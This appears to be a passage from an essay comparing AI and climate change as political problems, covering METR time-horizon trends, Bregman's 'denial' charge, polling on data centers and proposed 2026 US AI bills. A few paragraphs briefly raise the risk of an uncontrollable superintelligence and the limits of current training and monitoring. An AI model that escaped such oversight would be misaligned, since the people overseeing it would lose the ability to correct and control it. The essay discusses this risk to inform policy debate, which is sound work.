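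Capability tests can't settle much of the rest of the column. Wallace-Wells wrote about classrooms overtaken by AI and jobs that it might transform without eliminating. A longer time horizon doesn't show whether students are learning less, or whether a hospital will let a model do the work it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think such effects are harder to predict than the technology itself. They point out that AI companions surprised most observers, while election manipulation, which many people had expected, had not materialized by September 2025. This uncertainty supports Wallace-Wells's closing caution, which has aged better than the rest of the column.

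### Tenfold a year and a quarter of a degree

A rough calculation, which is neither Wallace-Wells's nor METR's, shows that the two problems develop at different speeds. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, it doubles about 3.3 times, or once every 3.6 months, which is slightly faster than the four months on METR's original chart. The planet is warming by about a quarter of a degree Celsius per decade, or 0.025 degrees a year.

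Suppose a legislature takes three years to pass a law and bring it into force. The world warms by less than a tenth of a degree in that time, which is hard to notice amid normal yearly variation. The time horizon would grow a thousandfold if the trend continued. From a round figure of ten hours, it would reach 10,000, or about five years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and the result is sensitive to the exact rate. Doubling every four months, for example, would produce about a 500-fold increase.

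Legislators could therefore pass a climate law based on today's measurements that still suited the problem when it took effect. An AI law that described the abilities of current models would probably be out of date by then. A law that made companies responsible for their systems, whatever those systems could do, might last longer. Delay on climate is still harmful even though warming is slow, because much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries and the damage from each lost year accumulates.

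The calculation compares speeds, not dangers. A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, and a short task can be more dangerous than a long one. The harm an AI system can do also depends on its goals, who controls it and how well others have protected themselves. A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times the risk. It doesn't even mean the model is ten times as useful, since it still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon.

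### Bregman's charge of denial

In his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman uses climate change to argue that people should be more worried about AI. He begins with Al Gore, who rode a scissor lift in the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* to show where carbon dioxide levels would be in fifty years. Bregman finds METR's graph of AI progress scarier than Gore's graph because it climbs much faster. He says that people on the left, his own side, now deny AI's progress just as the right denied warming.

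Bregman describes a similar retreat by climate deniers and AI sceptics. Climate deniers said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that fixing it would cost too much. AI sceptics called the models autocomplete, then said they would never reason, then that no serious business used them, and then that it was all a financial bubble. Bregman doesn't mention Wallace-Wells, who described chatbots in 2023 as an unreliable search engine, which would have suited Bregman's argument. Wallace-Wells's 2025 column suits the argument less well, because he took the bubble seriously and still expected AI to be immensely useful.

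The comparison with climate denial holds for what AI can already do. Anyone who still says that language models only imitate is rejecting test results, much as someone who brings a snowball to the Senate floor is rejecting temperature records. Bregman is probably also right that many sceptics tried an early chatbot, saw it fail and never looked again.

He is careless with the graph itself, though. He says AI capabilities are doubling every three months, but his own figures, from 30 seconds in 2022 to six hours in 2025, imply a doubling time of nearly four months. He also leaves out that the models fail half the time on tasks of the stated length. And a steeper line doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Scientists can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody has a similar way to estimate harm from hours of software work.

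"Denier" is the wrong word for people who accept the test results but doubt the forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but disagree with Patel about what will follow. Unlike forecasts of warming, forecasts of AI have no widely accepted range that would show either side to be contradicting the evidence.

The analogy also fails when applied to Bregman's remedies. He rejects a moratorium because data centers blocked in California would be built in Texas, and those blocked in Texas would be built in Abu Dhabi. He wants more AI expertise in government and international agreements like the nuclear treaties, but also rapid construction of data centers in democratic countries. Gore wanted to bring his line down, and no one who took it seriously would have proposed that democracies burn more coal to keep up with autocracies. Bregman's proposal makes sense if the worst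 danger is that a few companies or dictatorships will own the technology, and he does call power "the deepest risk of all." It makes less sense if the worst danger is an AI that nobody can control, because building more AI faster could bring that danger closer, whoever owns the data centers.

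## Polls and political history: control, attention and regulation

### The June 2023 argument

Wallace-Wells made his most direct attempt to apply a lesson from climate change to AI in a June 2023 Democracy Now! interview. Asked about the idea that AI might help solve the climate crisis, he answered that the crisis wasn't a technical problem, and that people should deal with AI as they deal with the climate, "in political terms rather than technological terms."

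He said the world already had the tools to eliminate perhaps 70 or 80 percent of its carbon emissions but lacked the will to use them. Nobody would get to the remaining emissions for two or three decades, and by then the tools for those would exist too. Governments had to decide what to build first and how to compensate both people already suffering from climate damage and those the new projects would displace. He thought smartphones had led people to imagine progress as downloading an app, whereas decarbonization means rebuilding energy, housing, transport and agriculture.

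Wallace-Wells criticized executives who expected AI to solve climate change. He said that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had suggested that AI had in effect already solved it. Wallace-Wells called this "another bait and switch," because people would wait for an algorithm when they already knew what to do.

A year later, Wallace-Wells (2024) was less dismissive in *How long will AI’s ‘slop’ era last?*, a column that an Indian newspaper reprinted. He distinguished chatbots from narrower machine-learning tools that sift large amounts of data. He wrote that such tools might make the electricity grid as much as 40 percent more efficient, and that they had already helped to improve batteries and solar cells and helped a mining company find the largest new copper deposits in a decade. This is consistent with what he said in 2023, since somebody still has to approve the mine and pay for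 the power lines, but better tools can make those political decisions easier by lowering the cost of such projects.

### Where AI lacks the tools

His argument about climate starts from the claim that the remedies exist, but the most serious AI risks have none. A month before the interview, Hinton had told Reuters that the answer to climate change was to "just stop burning carbon," while with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Fortune, 2023). Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, calls the climate problem a failure of will and the AI problem a failure of knowledge. Developers can train a model to behave well and monitor what it does, but these methods are imperfect. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system far more capable than its makers will do what they intend, and political will alone can't provide that guarantee.

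Hinton overstates the contrast a little, though. "Just stop training more powerful models" is as simple an instruction as "just stop burning carbon," and just as political. The two differ in what people can use instead. Solar and wind can replace much of the electricity from a closed coal plant, but there is no safe version of superintelligence, so a country that gives it up loses the hoped-for benefits along with the danger.

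Wallace-Wells was also talking mainly about harms that AI was already causing, and his analogy works better for those. One of his examples was trucking companies that track their drivers' eyes, which may prevent accidents but also moves the country closer to complete surveillance. A legislature can permit, limit or ban that practice without any advance in computer science. It can also decide whether companies may keep building more powerful systems. It can't make a superintelligence controllable, but it can fund the research and allow more time for it.

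### The May 2026 column

Wallace-Wells returned to the politics of AI in "A.I. Populism Is Here. And No One Is Ready," which the *Times* published on May 8, 2026. A blog post, *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026), reproduces long passages of it. He wrote that Americans were still storming town halls over data centers and worrying about their jobs, but that many had also come to see the biggest AI companies as "the new faces of American oligarchy." He described five companies, run by five people, that were promising to take over much of the country's economic, social and intellectual life. He said the list was so short that readers might know most of the five by first name (Sam, Dario, Elon and Mark), though Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was perhaps less famous.

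The writer Jasmine Sun had defined "AI populism" three weeks earlier as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted," whether or not it is useful. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a response to Sun, doubts that most people are forming any new worldview about AI and attributes their hostility to resentment of elites in general. Wallace-Wells's column fits either account, because he describes anger at who controls the technology.

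He supported this by comparing investments. In 2025, the United States spent more on AI infrastructure than on single-family homes, despite a shortage of perhaps 10 million homes. It built ten times as many data centers as Germany, which came second, and invested more than twenty times as much in AI as China, the next biggest investor. These figures show how much the country has staked on one industry, but not that AI took the money from housing. Investors who expect large profits from data centers wouldn't necessarily have built houses instead, and local rules often prevent new housing anyway.

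Wallace-Wells called AI "an enormously big bet for the American economy to have made." He had used the same image in a February conversation with Buller, one of the few places where he connects AI and climate change directly. He said that the United States had become the world's leading petrostate, but that its recent policy was better understood as "a big bet on AI" than as an embrace of fossil fuels for their own sake.

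In 2024, Wallace-Wells cited analysts who feared that AI investment was running hundreds of billions of dollars ahead of profits, and he asked what AI was for. In 2026, he was more concerned about who would end up with the power if that investment paid off.

But he also wrote that people in the field now talked more about diffusion, "the speed and shape of public uptake" once models leave the laboratory. If companies have to adapt AI to many different users and work around many obstacles, it could transform much of life without giving all the power to the leading labs or the five people in charge of them. The populists' fear of oligarchy would then be somewhat exaggerated, but he left the question open. He wrote the column four months before Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a much wider alarm.

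### What the polls measure

The column's most striking evidence of a backlash came from polling by Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate. In September 2025, voters' support for a new data center in their community exceeded opposition by 2 points. By February 2026, opposition exceeded support by 24 points, a swing of 26 points.

Later polls by other organizations had similar results. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center near them, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). In an October poll for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). About two-thirds opposed building more data centers anywhere in the country. The questions differ, so the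 results don't form a single trend line, but public opinion had clearly become more negative.

Polls about data centers only loosely measure opinion about AI, because people may object to the noise, water use or electricity prices, as they would with any large industrial building. McKibben (2026), in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, agrees that such local worries matter, but thinks people also saw the fight over data centers as a chance to stand up to oligarchs. McKibben is a veteran climate campaigner who took part in some of these local fights, and his view closely matches Wallace-Wells's.

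Disliking AI also doesn't necessarily mean voting on it. Boudreau (2026) reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* on a September poll by Navigator Research in which 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That was more than double the share in December, but far behind the cost of living and jobs. A majority said they used AI at least once a day, and many trusted neither party to handle it.

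Some opposition to data centers is about the climate. Americans had grown more worried about AI's environmental effects over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). McKibben cites a forecast that data centers will burn an extra 15 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day by 2035 to make electricity, which is more than any country now uses except China, Russia, Iran and the United States. Burning that much gas would release roughly 300 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to about 0.6 percent of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions of about 50 billion tons, not counting methane leaks. The investment strategist Aniket Shah says in McKibben's *Hold my (warm) beer* (2026) that growth in demand from data centers isn't among the top five causes of emissions. Data center growth is a serious local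 problem and benefits gas companies, but it is a small part of global warming.

### Who controls each danger

Greenhouse gases come from billions of people who drive, heat their homes and eat meat, under nearly two hundred governments, so no government could stop warming alone. As Wallace-Wells told Buller, China emits by far the most and also installs two-thirds of the world's new renewable energy, while American emissions have been falling for almost twenty years even though the country is the largest producer of oil and gas. The most advanced AI, by contrast, comes from a handful of companies, and the five that Wallace-Wells named are all American-owned.

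AI ought to be easier to regulate than carbon emissions. Inspectors would have only a few firms to visit, and a data center that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. One law in one country could cover most of the leading developers, whereas a carbon law has to change the behavior of almost everyone, including people who can't afford a new car or boiler.

But a handful of rich companies can also resist a law more effectively than scattered consumers can. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites reporting that AI money in the 2028 presidential campaign will far exceed what the industry spent on the midterms. The companies also have allies. When Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania proposed limits on data centers, McKibben notes, a trade group for gas producers objected because its members were counting on data centers as customers. And American law doesn't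 bind Chinese developers or control what happens to a model once its maker has published it for anyone to download.

The oil industry offers a precedent. Heatmap's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026) reports that Exxon's scientists concluded around 1980 that growing use of fossil fuels could have "potentially catastrophic" effects. One of them said humanity had five to ten years before hard choices about energy might become critical. The scientists told Exxon's executives, but the company later spent years publicly casting doubt on the science. AI executives, by contrast, have publicized the danger. In September 2026, several of them supported some form of slowdown, which McKibben says had never happened in forty years of the climate fight. By speaking openly, they have warned lawmakers much earlier than Exxon did, although their companies went on building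 AI.

### Two collective action problems

Emissions continued partly because of a collective action problem: all countries would gain if they all cut emissions, but each gains by not cutting its own. Suppose that cutting a ton of emissions costs a country $50 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, only $5 of it in that country. The world gains $50 overall, but the country loses $45. Other countries face similar costs and benefits, so each waits for the others to act.

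An AI company that pauses on its own loses customers, investors and staff to its rivals. The pause may not make anyone safer either, because a competitor can build much the same system a few months later. In this respect AI is a harder problem than climate change, because a country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces warming slightly.

Wallace-Wells described a closer parallel when he talked to Buller about fire. In the recent urban fires, flames spread from house to house, so fireproofing one house gives little protection unless the neighbors do the same. He said that Californians almost always resist when officials propose fireproofing changes, and that the resulting rules are weak and often unenforced. He drew no comparison with AI, but a homeowner who fireproofs alone is in much the same position as an AI company that pauses alone.

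The incentives to race also depend on what the companies believe. A country that emits carbon passes most of the damage on to others, but an executive whose superintelligence killed everyone would die too, and would have no reason to build it if that outcome were certain. The race continues because the executives are unsure, think they can manage the danger, or would rather build it themselves than leave it to somebody worse. Agreement about the evidence could therefore restrain AI developers more than it has restrained polluters, who can accept climate science and still profit from ignoring it.

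This is an argument for a proposal Hassabis made in October 2023. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he said that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate and must not delay as long with AI. He suggested that oversight could start with a body similar to the IPCC. The IPCC can't order anyone to cut emissions, and emissions kept rising for decades after its first report. But governments added other measures, including the Paris Agreement, net-zero commitments and, in Australia, mandatory disclosure of companies' climate risks. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) considers this response still inadequate, but enormous compared with what the world has done about AI.

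### How climate left politics

Wallace-Wells's account of the climate movement is a warning against relying on polls. He told Buller that surveys in rich countries showed about as much concern about climate change as ever, yet the issue had "almost entirely dropped out of political discourse." Before the pandemic, powerful people at Davos had repeated the language of activists. He said that much of this was empty, but that activists could at least hold leaders to their promises, which leaders were no longer making.

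The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 especially struck Wallace-Wells. Climate advocates had sometimes half hoped that a disaster in a rich, famous place would force a political response, which Hurricane Katrina had not done when it hit poor, largely Black parts of New Orleans. The fires killed dozens of people and destroyed thousands of homes, many of them in one of the country's wealthiest neighborhoods, but no mass protests followed. Some residents blamed the mayor or the fire chief, and others treated the fires as an extreme version of something the city had always known. In a *Times* column a year later, which Buller quoted to him, Wallace-Wells wrote that "prophecy burns hotter when pronounced than fulfilled."

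Meanwhile, solar power spread quickly, often without new policies to support it. Pakistanis fed up with an unreliable grid put so many cheap Chinese panels on their roofs that they effectively doubled the country's generating capacity in a year. Even in the United States, where Donald Trump was trying to stop it, 92.5 percent of new energy capacity in 2025 was renewable. Wallace-Wells's explanation was simply that the energy had become much cheaper.

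Wallace-Wells claimed in 2023 that the climate crisis is political and not technological, which is hard to reconcile with the growth of clean energy despite fading political will. Clean energy grew because technology had changed what was in people's interest. Politics still mattered, since subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere had helped to bring prices down. He pointed out that the new energy was mostly adding to fossil fuels without replacing them, so emissions remained at or near their peak. Replacing fossil fuels also depends on politics, because it means closing coal plants that still make money.

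He drew no lessons for AI from this history, but some seem reasonable. Public hostility to AI could stay high for years without producing laws. A serious accident might not change that if people blamed it on one careless company, as many blamed the Los Angeles fires on local officials. AI also has no equivalent of cheap solar panels, which now give many people a self-interested reason to buy clean energy. AI companies' self-interest leads them to build more powerful models, so restraint depends more on politics than decarbonization does.

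### Congress in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, attention to AI rose as attention to climate had in 2019. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) reported that fear of AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation." At New York's climate week in September, McKibben found AI "horning in" as another existential crisis, and Shah asked the finance industry not to let it overshadow the effort to cut emissions. AI can't be the main reason climate faded from politics, though, because Wallace-Wells was describing that decline seven months earlier. McKibben hoped a politician would take up both causes. Trump called concern about either one a "hoax," according to Gearino's *AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* (2026).

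Congress was slow to pass laws in response to the alarm. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill, in what *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described as an unusual moment of agreement. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), another Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws.

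By early December, the proposals were much stronger. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to stop dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
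| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A license for each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause others, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican. The White House had begun to act without Congress. Wallace-Wells had reported in May that it was considering a federal review of new models before release, which he called a possible "U-turn." Hashim and colleagues say the administration's approach now amounts to requiring approval. Its AI task force also gave the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop such measures more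 easily than repeal a law.

Laws can also be undone. Wallace-Wells told Buller that the enthusiasm of 2019 eventually produced the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, and that Trump had since "torpedoed much of it." Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which is a long time given how fast AI is improving, and the 2028 presidential campaign would be under way by then. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, but climate polls were also encouraging in 2019.
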